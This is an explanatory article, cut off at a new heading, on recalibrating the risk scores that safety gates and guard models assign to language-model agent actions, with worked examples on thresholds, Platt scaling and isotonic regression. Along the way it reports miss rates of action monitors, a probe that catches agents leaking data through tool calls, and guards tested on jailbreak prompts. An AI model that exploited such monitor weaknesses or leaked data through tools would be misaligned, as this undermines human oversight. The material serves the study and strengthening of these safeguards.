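# Recalibrating language-model risk scores, and whether their thresholds survive a change of domain or model version

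## What is a calibrated risk score, and what does a threshold on it decide?

A risk score is a number that a model assigns to a text or a proposed action, and a higher number means that harm is more likely. Content moderation has relied on such scores for years. They are now also used to screen the actions of language-model agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to send messages, edit files or move money. A classifier scores each proposed action, and a rule called the gate compares the score with a fixed threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the action runs; otherwise the gate blocks it or sends it to a person.

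A raw score is usually not a probability. For example, far fewer than 90% of the actions scored 0.9 may be harmful. Recalibration corrects this with a calibration map, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities. The map is fitted on a calibration set of cases with known outcomes, and the threshold usually comes from labelled cases too. The map and the threshold therefore depend on those cases and on the model that scored them, and may stop working when the agent takes on other tasks or a provider replaces the model.

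Developers build automatic gates largely because people review requests less carefully the more of them they have to approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts. In a later test, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hid one clearly dangerous command among the prompts shown to each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic gate caught 89%.

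### An office assistant and its errors

In this invented example, an office assistant agent has an email tool and a payment tool, and a model scores each action the agent proposes from 0 to 1. In one quarter the agent proposes 10,000 actions, and staff later judge all of them, including those the gate stopped (few real offices could do this). They find 100 harmful actions, such as emailing the payroll file to an outside address or paying an invoice with altered bank details, and 9,900 harmless ones. The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is therefore 1%. The actions break down by score as follows.

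| Raw score | Actions | Harmful among them | Average score | Observed share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.30 | 9,420 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.07% |
| 0.30 to 0.59 | 400 | 12 | 0.45 | 3% |
| 0.60 and above | 180 | 81 | 0.80 | 45% |

A threshold of 0.60 stops 180 actions, of which 99 are harmless. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the gate stops, is therefore 99 in 9,900, or 1%. The gate lets 19 of the 100 harmful actions through, so its miss rate is 19%. Together, the two rates are the threshold's operating point. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 raises the false-positive rate to 4.9% and reduces the miss rate to 7%. For a given score, lowering the threshold can reduce misses only by risking more needless stops.

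Claude Code's gate has the same trade-off, although its classifier gives a yes or a no instead of a number. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When the same classifier then reviewed the actions the filter had flagged, reasoning before it answered, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. Anthropic measured the false positives on 10,000 real tool calls but the misses on only 52 real incidents, so 17% is about nine missed actions. A miss rate depends on the harmful actions tested as well as on the gate. It was 11% on the commands shown to the paid testers, and 7% on synthetic attacks by the evaluator Apollo Research after Anthropic had strengthened the gate.

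### Ranking and calibration

Ranking harmful actions above harmless ones and matching observed frequencies of harm are separate strengths of a risk score. AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The table below shows two risk scores for each of the same six actions by the office assistant.

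| Proposed action | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email meeting notes to the team | harmless | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Answer a customer's question | harmless | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Pay the monthly phone bill | harmless | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Forward an invoice to accounting | harmless | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Email the payroll file to an outside address | harmful | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Pay an invoice with altered bank details | harmful | 0.99 | 0.33 |
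| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Two harmful and four harmless actions make eight pairs, and score A orders all eight correctly. If the payroll email had scored 0.915, it would have scored higher than only two of the four harmless actions, and the AUROC would have been 6/8, or 0.75. Yet score A is useless as a probability, since it gives the phone bill a 92% chance of being harmful. Score B gives all six actions 0.33, which matches the third of them that are harmful, but nobody could use it to tell one action from another. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, in general, a constant score equal to the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

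Applying a strictly increasing function to a score preserves the order of cases, and hence the AUROC, but can widen or narrow the gap between the score and the outcome. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) includes a short proof. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports no calibration measure because its results all rest on ranking, and it warns that anyone who needs probabilities would have to add a calibration stage and validate it separately. During tuning of *STARS* (2026), a system that scores an agent's requests to invoke a skill, the settings that surfaced more high-risk requests within a fixed review budget sometimes made calibration worse.

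Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the actions scored 0.2 turn out harmful. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that checks 123 rain forecasts this way. Fifteen of them put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of those (53%), so these forecasts were a little low. A single forecast can't show whether forecasts are calibrated, because calibration is a property of many cases together.

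A reliability diagram plots the same comparison. It groups cases into score bins and plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical one. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. The office assistant's three bins lie below it, with an average score of 0.02 against an observed frequency of 0.0007, 0.45 against 0.03, and 0.80 against 0.45, so the raw scores overstate the risk.

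Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and frequency in the diagram, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. For the office assistant it is 0.942 × 0.019 + 0.040 × 0.42 + 0.018 × 0.35, or about 0.04. The average is small because 94% of the actions sit in the lowest bin, where the gap is 0.019. Around the thresholds of 0.30 and 0.60, the scores are wrong by 35 to 42 percentage points. ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which of several methods looks best.

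The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A harmful payment scored 0.80 adds 0.04 to the sum, and a harmless email scored 0.80 adds 0.64. Lower is better, and improving either calibration or separation reduces it. Where harm is rare, however, scores that don't separate harmful from harmless actions can still have a low Brier score. Giving all 10,000 office actions a score of 0.01 yields a Brier score of 0.0099, with an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

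*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that scores an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. On 128 held-out synthetic plans, the raw score had an ECE of 0.085 and a Brier score of 0.051. Platt scaling, a fitting method explained in the next section, reduced them to 0.013 and 0.041. The raw score was already far better than a constant score equal to the base rate, which would have had a Brier score of about 0.157 because 103 of the 128 plans were unsafe. That base rate is very different from that of an office where one action in a hundred is harmful. The sample is also small enough that some of the 15 bins are nearly empty, a limitation noted in the paper.

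### Cost-based and rate-based thresholds

A cost-based threshold follows from the price of each error. Let C_stop be the cost of stopping a harmless action, C_harm the cost of letting a harmful one run, and p the probability that the action is harmful. If correct decisions cost nothing, running the action has an expected cost of p × C_harm and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_stop. Stopping is cheaper when

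p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_harm).

If a needless stop costs the office €5 of a clerk's time and a harmful action costs €95 on average, the threshold is 5/(5 + 95), or 0.05. At that probability of harm, stopping and acting both cost €4.75 on average. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule for any table of costs and showed that a bank can be right to refuse a large card transaction that is probably legitimate. The threshold varies with the stakes of each case, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes. For a payment that could lose €10,000, the office's threshold would be about 0.0005.

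By the formula, the common default threshold of 0.5 is right when both errors are equally bad and the scores are calibrated. Moderation guards seldom meet these conditions. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) varied the threshold of two guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, on harmful and harmless texts in English and Southeast Asian languages. The F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are harmful, peaked at thresholds near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose.

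A cost-based threshold makes sense only for calibrated probabilities. If the office applies 0.05 to its raw scores, it stops all 400 actions in the middle bin, whose average score is 0.45. Only 12 of them are harmful, so the office spends 388 × €5 = €1,940 on needless stops to prevent 12 × €95 = €1,140 of harm. With calibrated scores, those actions would score about 0.03, below the threshold, and would run. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) likewise objects that a fixed cost threshold guarantees no error rate when probabilities are overconfident.

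A rate-based threshold needs no probabilities. The office sorts the raw scores of its 9,900 harmless actions and picks the value that only 99 of them reach, which is 0.60. The gate then stops 1% of harmless actions, whether a score of 0.60 corresponds to a 45% chance of harm or some other chance. Elkan similarly recommended finding the threshold empirically, instead of trusting the formula, for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases correctly but tend to give probabilities that are too extreme. However, the rate alone doesn't show whether the harm prevented justifies the false alarms. At the office's costs, 0.60 happens to be the better of its two thresholds, at €2,300 for the quarter against €3,100 for 0.30.

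*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) sets a threshold in this way on real tool calls. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to catch calls that leak information. The threshold flagged 5% of benign control calls. On test runs of the open model Qwen3-32B, it caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the calls in runs where the agent refused to leak. Only 24% of all flagged calls were real leaks. The false-alarm rate is also per call, and the median refusing run had 23 calls. If flags were independent, about 73% of runs of that length would contain at least one false alarm, which is tolerable if a flag only prompts a second look but not if it halts the agent. A stricter threshold flagged 0.1% of the calls in refusing runs and caught 21% of the leaks.

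Rate-based thresholds need scores that vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines an image and text moderation guard that reasons before giving a verdict. The guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and at a 1% false-positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

A threshold can also be set to control a rate other than the false-positive rate. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile apps, picks its threshold so that the expected share of actions that are both harmful and executed stays under a chosen limit. This guarantee holds even if the score is badly calibrated, as long as new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. For the office assistant at a threshold of 0.60, that share is 19 in 10,000, or 0.19%. The limit has to suit the base rate. Only 1% of the office assistant's actions are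 harmful, so it would meet a 2% limit even if every action were executed.

Many gates have three outcomes and so use two thresholds. The office might allow actions scoring below 0.60, block those scoring 0.95 or more, and send the rest to a clerk. Each threshold has its own operating point and can be set using either costs or rates.

### What can change after fitting

The base rate, the inputs and the scoring model can all change after the map and the threshold are set. A wave of invoice fraud might raise the office's base rate from 1% to 5%, which changes the probability of harm at a given score even if harmful and harmless actions each look the same as before. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates, for 100,000 hypothetical interactions, that the share of alarms that are real can vary more than tenfold with the base rate while the AUROC stays the same. Elkan's classical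 formula corrects probabilities for a new base rate, provided that the distribution of inputs within the harmful cases and within the harmless cases stays the same.

New inputs break that condition. The office may give its assistant a file-management tool, or the classifier may never have seen agent actions. In a test of *Parallax* (2026), a security system for agents, one classifier was trained on the text of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants to hijack a model. When that classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier was responsible for 14 of the blocked actions, including emails and file writes. It labelled them as injections with a confidence of 1.00, so raising the threshold would have done almost nothing to let them through.

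The scoring model can change while the office and its work stay the same. The provider of a hosted model may replace it, sometimes without an announcement. An ordinary email that used to score 0.58 might then score 0.63, and a threshold still set at 0.60 would stop it.

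## How do Platt scaling and isotonic regression turn raw scores into probabilities?

In the office example, the middle group of actions had an average raw score of 0.45, and 3% of them turned out harmful. A calibration map corrects this kind of mismatch at every score. Methods for fitting the map differ mainly in how much they assume about its shape. Platt scaling assumes an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, while isotonic regression assumes only that the map never falls as the score rises.

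### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) devised his method for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output can be any real number. He left the trained classifier as it was and fitted a second, much smaller model to its outputs:

p = sigmoid(a·s + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Here s is the raw score, p is the probability that the case is harmful, and the sigmoid function maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The number a sets how steeply p rises with s, and b shifts the curve left or right.

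The formula is a straight line on another scale. The odds of harm are p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm is the log-odds. Inverting the sigmoid gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = a·s + b, so Platt scaling fits well when the log-odds of harm rise in a straight line with the score. One case in which they do follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that the scores of harmful actions form a bell curve with mean μ₁, that those of harmless actions form one with mean μ₀, and that both have the same variance σ². If π is the base rate, the squared terms cancel and leave

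ln(p/(1 − p)) = [(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²]·s + ln(π/(1 − π)) − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/(2σ²).

The slope a is the distance between the two groups' means divided by their shared variance, and b contains the remaining terms, including the base rate. If the two variances differ, a term in s² remains, so no choice of a and b is exactly right.

Maximum likelihood picks the a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. If t is the target for each calibration case, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, this means minimising

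F(a, b) = −Σ [t·ln p + (1 − t)·ln(1 − p)].

At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives Σ(t − p) = 0 and Σ s·(t − p) = 0. The first condition means that the fitted probabilities add up to the number of harmful cases. The second means that the remaining errors have no upward or downward trend as the score rises. The fitted curve can still be wrong in other ways, such as being too high at both ends and too low in the middle.

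Lin, Lin and Weng proved in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that F is convex, so the fit has a single best a and b unless every calibration case has the same score. They also found that Platt's published pseudo-code mistakenly used the last case's target when computing F for every case. Even after they corrected this, rounding caused an average of 589 overflow errors per fit on one of their two test datasets, and some fits stopped short of the best a and b. Their replacement algorithm had no such errors, and the software library LIBSVM adopted it. Their formula has the opposite sign, 1/(1 + exp(A·s + B)), so anyone copying A and B from software that uses it has to set a = −A and b = −B.

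Platt also moved the targets slightly away from 1 and 0. With N₊ harmful and N₋ harmless cases in the calibration set, he used

t = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for harmful cases and t = 1/(N₋ + 2) for harmless ones.

A set of four cases shows why Platt scaling uses targets less extreme than 0 and 1. Two harmless actions score −1 and two harmful ones score +1. With targets of 0 and 1, every increase in a improves the fit, so a grows without limit and the probabilities approach 0 and 1. With Platt's targets of 1/4 and 3/4, the best fit is a = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and b = 0, so a score of +1 becomes 0.75. Wikipedia's *Platt scaling* explains these targets through Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. After two harmful cases out of two, the estimated chance that the next one is harmful is 3/4.

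The adjustment matters most when harm is rare and the calibration set is small. With 2 harmful cases among 60, the harmful share is 3.3%, but the smoothed targets and the fitted probabilities both average 4.1%. With the office's 100 harmful cases among 10,000, the difference is negligible.

### Platt scaling on the log-odds

Classifiers built on language models often give scores between 0 and 1. Fitting the sigmoid directly to such scores would distort them even if they were perfectly calibrated, because no a and b make sigmoid(a·s + b) equal to s for every score. The curve that matches s in value and slope at 0.5 has a = 4 and b = −2, and it maps a correct score of 0.01 to 0.12.

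The remedy is to convert the score to log-odds before fitting:

p = sigmoid(a·ln(s/(1 − s)) + b)

With a = 1 and b = 0, the sigmoid undoes the log-odds and p equals s, so a calibrated score passes through unchanged. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) give this as their reason for fitting on log-odds in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so the software must first replace it with a value such as 0.001 or 0.999.

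If a scorer's fitted values are a = 0.5 and b = −2.5, an action with a raw score of 0.9 gets a probability of about 0.20. The odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9, and ln 9 is 2.197. Then 0.5 × 2.197 − 2.5 = −1.401, and the sigmoid of −1.401 is 0.198. It is quicker to work in odds, raising them to the power a and multiplying by e^b. The odds of 9 become 3, then 3 × 0.082 = 0.246, which converts back to a probability of 0.246/1.246, or about 0.20. Other scores change as follows.

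| Raw score | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

An a below 1 means that the raw scores were too extreme, and a negative b means that they generally overstated the risk. With this map, the probability of harm exceeds 0.5 only when the raw score is above 0.993. The office's cost-based probability threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.29.

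### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher raw score never gets a lower probability, without assuming an S-shaped curve. Among all maps g that meet this requirement, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set, Σ(y − g(s))², where s is the raw score and y is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this map exactly. It sorts the cases by score and starts with one block per distinct score. Each block's value is the share of its cases that are harmful. Whenever a block has a higher value than the next block up the scale, the algorithm merges the two and recalculates the share. It stops when no block has a higher value than the next.

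Suppose that eight actions, sorted by score, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Raw score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 0.3 with 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 0.6 with 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Merge 0.5 with both | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

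The values fall from 1 to 0 between the scores 0.3 and 0.4, so the algorithm merges those two actions and gives both a value of 0.5. The values fall again between the scores 0.6 and 0.7. Merging that pair also gives a value of 0.5, which is lower than the value of 1 at the score of 0.5, so the algorithm merges all three actions and gives each a value of 2/3. For a new action whose score lies between two of these scores, software either interpolates or uses the value of a neighbouring block.

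*Beta calibration* (Kull, Filho and Flach, 2017) also describes isotonic calibration through the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The curve's convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging line around it, consists of straight segments, and each segment corresponds to one block. The slope of a segment estimates how many times more common its scores are among harmful cases than among harmless ones. In the example, the block from 0.5 to 0.7 holds two of the four harmful actions and one of the four harmless ones, so its slope is 0.5/0.25 = 2. The base-rate odds are 4 to 4, or 1, so the odds of harm in the block are 2 × 1 = 2 and the probability is 2/3, as before.

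Isotonic regression fits its steps to the data, so a single label can change the probabilities substantially. If a reviewer relabelled the action at 0.7 as harmful, the top four outcomes would all be 1, and the probability for a score of 0.5 would jump from 0.67 to 1. The ends of the scale are especially fragile. Every score below the lowest-scoring harmful case gets a probability of exactly 0, so no cost-based threshold, however low, would stop such an action. Some users therefore limit the output to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. Actions within a block also share one probability even if their raw scores differed, a side effect discussed in the next section.

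### Temperature scaling, beta calibration and histogram binning

Temperature scaling keeps only the slope of the log-odds version of Platt scaling:

p = sigmoid(ln(s/(1 − s)) / T)

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found this one-parameter variant "surprisingly effective". It suits a model whose log-odds are all too large or too small by the same factor.

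However, temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. The office's scores need such a move, because the top group's average score was 0.80 but only 45% of those actions were harmful. Turning 0.45 into the observed 0.03 would take a T of about 0.06, which would push the top group's average to practically 1. Correcting a risk score that overstates rare harm requires the b term, which temperature scaling omits.

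Beta calibration adds a third number:

p = sigmoid(a₁·ln s − a₂·ln(1 − s) + b), with a₁ and a₂ at least 0

The form is exactly right if the scores of harmful and harmless cases each follow their own beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. With a₁ = a₂, the formula is Platt scaling on the log-odds, and with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 0 it leaves the score unchanged. Unequal values of a₁ and a₂ let the map bend differently near 0 and near 1. Kull and colleagues show that fitting the map is as easy as fitting a logistic curve, and in their experiments it beat Platt scaling for two older classifiers, naive Bayes and AdaBoost.

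Histogram binning involves no curve at all. The user divides the scores into bins, and each score gets the observed frequency of its bin:

p = harmful calibration cases in the bin / all calibration cases in the bin

The office's first table is already such a map, with the values 0.0007, 0.03 and 0.45. Binning works when the risk is nearly constant within each bin. Unlike isotonic regression, it uses bins that the user chooses beforehand, and a higher bin can get a lower probability than a lower one. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, compared ten methods on data from a 1998 data-mining contest and concluded that binning significantly improved the probabilities of naive Bayes classifiers.

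### Bias, variance and the size of the calibration set

A map with few adjustable numbers can have the wrong shape however much data it is fitted to (bias), while one with many can fit chance patterns in its calibration set (variance). The office's three groups show both problems.

The bias can be estimated by treating every action in a group as if it had the group's average score. A Platt map on the log-odds that passes exactly through the middle and top groups has a ≈ 2.06 and b ≈ −3.06. At the lowest group's average score of 0.02, it gives a probability of about 0.000015. That would mean 0.14 harmful actions among the group's 9,420, but staff found seven. Maximum likelihood would compromise among the three groups, but no values of a and b fit them all. Beta calibration can pass through all three, with a₁ ≈ 0.67, a₂ ≈ 2.86 and b ≈ −4.65, but a curve with three parameters can usually match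 three points, so the match is no evidence that the curve is right between them.

Using more bins increases the variance of each estimate. In the top group, 45% of the 180 actions are harmful, and a single bin estimates that share with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Splitting the group into eighteen bins of ten actions each would show finer detail, but the standard error in each bin would be about 16 points. Splitting the lowest group into ten bins would leave an average of 0.7 harmful actions per bin, so about half the bins would contain none and assign a probability of zero.

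| Method | Numbers to fit | Fits well when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | the log-odds are off by one common factor | cannot move a score across 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | the log-odds of harm are a straight line in the input | wrong at the ends if the true relation bends |
| Beta calibration | 3 | the scores in each class follow beta distributions | still a fixed family of curves |
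| Histogram binning | one per bin | the risk is nearly constant within each bin | noisy where a bin holds few cases |
| Isotonic regression | one per block | the risk never falls as the score rises | overfits small sets, gives probabilities of 0 and 1 |

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on a range of classifiers in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*. Platt scaling did better on small calibration sets, and isotonic regression matched or beat it once the sets reached somewhere between about 200 and 1,000 cases. When harm is rare, the total number of cases is a poor guide to whether there is enough data, because even a large set may contain few harmful ones. A random sample of 60 office actions would more often than not contain no harmful actions, and then no method could fit a useful map from scores to probabilities.

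In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) fit a curve such as Platt's, sort its outputs into bins, and replace each output with the average output in its bin. Only the curve has to be fitted to labels. Ignoring constant factors, this method needs about 1/ε² + B labelled cases to reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, while histogram binning needs about B/ε². For ten bins and an error of 0.02, that is 2,510 cases instead of 25,000. The paper also shows that ECE understates the error of maps with continuous outputs, because gaps in opposite directions within a bin cancel.

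### Scores with only a few distinct values

A language model that states its risk score in words or digits tends to reuse the same few numbers. Alves and Vermeersch measured this on question answering with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Their scores estimate the chance that an answer is correct, so higher is better. The model used 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers when it reported a score along with its answer, and 13 when it judged the answer in a separate call. The other two scores in the table are continuous: the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and the output of a linear classifier that the researchers trained on the model's internal activations.

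| Score | AUROC | ECE before Platt scaling | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Word probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Separate judging call | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Score stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Before Platt scaling, the classifier on activations had the worst ECE. It was underconfident because its training had given less weight to correct answers, which were three times as common as wrong ones. In principle, a weight of one third divides the odds by three, and adding b = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 to the logit would undo that. As a second cause, Alves and Vermeersch point to stricter grading of the training answers than of the test answers.

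Apart from small effects of binning, the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, and a recalibration map can repair only the reliability term. Reliability is the squared gap between score and observed frequency, averaged over the bins. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the bins spread around the overall rate, and uncertainty depends only on that rate. For the classifier on activations, the Brier score was 0.07 − 0.064 + 0.154 = 0.16. Platt scaling reduced reliability to 0.0001, which lowered the Brier score to 0.09. The score stated with the answer had a resolution of only 0.012, so recalibration could hardly improve its Brier score.

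When scores take few distinct values, isotonic regression gives almost the same result as histogram binning with one bin per value. Both map each value to its observed frequency, except that isotonic regression merges neighbouring values where the frequency falls as the score rises. This works well for common values, but in this test almost all the answers shared one value, so the frequencies for the others rested on few cases. Platt scaling fits a single curve to all the values. It may be slightly off at each one, but its estimates for rare values also draw on data from the common one. The choice hardly matters for a guard that scores nearly everything 0 or 1, like the one in the previous section. Platt scaling has two parameters, enough to match two frequencies, so it agrees with histogram binning apart from the effect of its smoothed targets. A strictly increasing map also adds no distinct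 scores, so it gives no new choices of threshold.

### Cross-fitting

A calibration map looks better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones. The difference is extreme for isotonic regression, which sets each block's probability to the observed frequency in that block, so the map is always perfectly calibrated on its own calibration set. Its Brier score on the eight actions above is 0.146.

Cross-fitting gives a fairer test from the same labels. The user splits the cases into folds, fits the map on all but one, and applies it to the fold left out. Repeating this for each fold gives every case a probability from a map fitted without that case's label.

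Suppose the eight actions are split into two folds, the first with scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and the second with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The outcomes in the second fold are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so isotonic regression fitted to it gives a map that is 0 up to a score of 0.4 and 1 from 0.6 upwards. Applied to the first fold, this map gives 0 to the harmful action at 0.3 and 1 to the harmless one at 0.7, the largest possible errors. The map from the first fold does somewhat better on the second. With interpolation between known scores, the overall Brier score is 0.38. Predicting the base rate of 0.5 for every action would have scored 0.25, so isotonic regression, which looked good on the data it was fitted to, does worse on held-out data than a constant prediction.

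A map with two adjustable numbers fitted to thousands of cases runs much less risk of this. Alves and Vermeersch cross-fitted their Platt maps in ten folds, each with the same share of correct answers, and the ECE values in the table above come from that procedure. They also chose each threshold on nine folds and checked it on the tenth. For one classifier, which saw only the text of the question, passage and answer, they chose the threshold so that 97% of accepted answers would be correct. On the held-out folds, 94.2% were correct, so the error rate was 5.8%, nearly twice the intended 3%.

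A classifier usually separates its training cases better than new ones, so a map fitted to its scores on those training cases would be too confident. Platt scaling therefore needs scores from held-out cases or from cross-validation, in which each case gets its score from a classifier trained without it.

After using cross-fitting to estimate how well a method performs, the user normally fits the final map on all the cases. Related cases should stay in the same fold. If the office assistant sends 40 nearly identical reminder emails in one run, putting some in the fitting folds and some in the test fold makes the test too easy. Cross-fitting also tests the map only on cases like those in the calibration set, so a map that performs well can still fail in a new domain.

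### The NEXUS calibration table

NEXUS, the plan monitor from the previous section, provides one of the few published comparisons of Platt scaling and isotonic regression on agent actions. Its risk score comes from a logistic regression on nine features of a plan, such as its length, its estimated cost and whether any step is irreversible. Hossain and colleagues fit both methods on 60 plans held back from the training set and tested them on 128 other plans.

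| Map | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

Hossain and colleagues chose Platt scaling and wrote that it had the lowest ECE, but their table shows a lower value for isotonic regression on both measures. Their other reason, that isotonic regression might overfit only 60 plans, is sounder. If the proportion of safe plans was the same as in the test set, only about a dozen of the 60 were safe.

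The test set is too small to show which map is better. Changing one label among the 128 plans can move the ECE by up to 1/128, or about 0.008, which is eight times the difference between the two maps. The Brier score gap of 0.003 amounts to a total squared error of 0.38 over all 128 plans, and one confident mistake adds almost 1. Even a perfectly calibrated score with a Brier score of 0.041 would, on average, show an ECE of roughly 0.014 or more on 128 cases by chance, and both maps are already at that level. The drop in ECE from the raw score's 0.085 is large enough that some improvement is likely.

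The paper also lists 300 training, 63 validation and 128 test plans, but the benchmark has only 428 plans, which the training and test sets already account for. Either some plans appear in two sets or one of the numbers is wrong. All the plans come from nine templates, so the test plans resemble the calibration plans more than real agent actions would.

### Guard models in 2024

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest early study of calibration in safety classifiers. It covers nine guard models, which are language models trained to label texts as safe or unsafe, and 12 public benchmarks of user prompts and model responses. The results are dated, since the guards are from 2023 and 2024, but the study shows how the choice of calibration method can limit the correction.

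The researchers calculated each guard's probability from its logits for the two label words (logits are the raw values a language model gives to possible next words). Their expected calibration error (ECE) compares the guard's confidence in the label it chose with how often that label was right. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. On prompts written to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

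Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling and two methods that need no labels. They chose each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other benchmarks. Contextual calibration divides the probability of each label by the probability the guard gives that label for an empty input, here a single space. Batch calibration divides by the average probability over a batch of unlabelled texts. Temperature scaling gave the lowest average ECE on responses for six of the nine guards, lowering it by between half a point and just over three points. Contextual calibration was best on prompts for four of the six guards that could classify them.

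Contextual calibration adds a constant to the log-odds, which is the b that temperature scaling lacks. However, it takes that constant from one artificial input. WildGuard labelled a single space as safe with a probability of 99.5%, so the method multiplied its odds of "unsafe" by 199. On SimpleSafetyTests, where all 100 prompts are harmful, the ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where about two thirds of the prompts are safe, it rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. When a benchmark contains only harmful texts, any shift towards "unsafe" lowers the ECE, whether or not the guard needs that correction.

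A small labelled set from the same source as the test prompts helped more than the borrowed one. On the prompts of the WildGuardMix benchmark, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 28.6%. The temperature from XSTest reduced it to 26.0%, and a temperature fitted on 100 cases from WildGuardMix's own training data reduced it to 19.9%. Much of the remaining error probably could not be removed by any temperature, because Llama Guard's mistakes were mostly in one direction. It missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts in this benchmark and stopped only 2.4% of the harmless ones. Raising T lowers such a guard's confidence that a harmful prompt is safe but never moves the prompt's score across 0.5. A Platt map fitted on the same 100 cases could have done both, but temperature scaling was the only method using labels that Liu and colleagues tested.

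## Which decisions does recalibration change?

A calibration map changes the scores a gate uses but often leaves the gate's decisions unchanged. Whether the decisions change depends on the map's shape and how the operator sets the threshold.

### Strictly increasing maps keep the order

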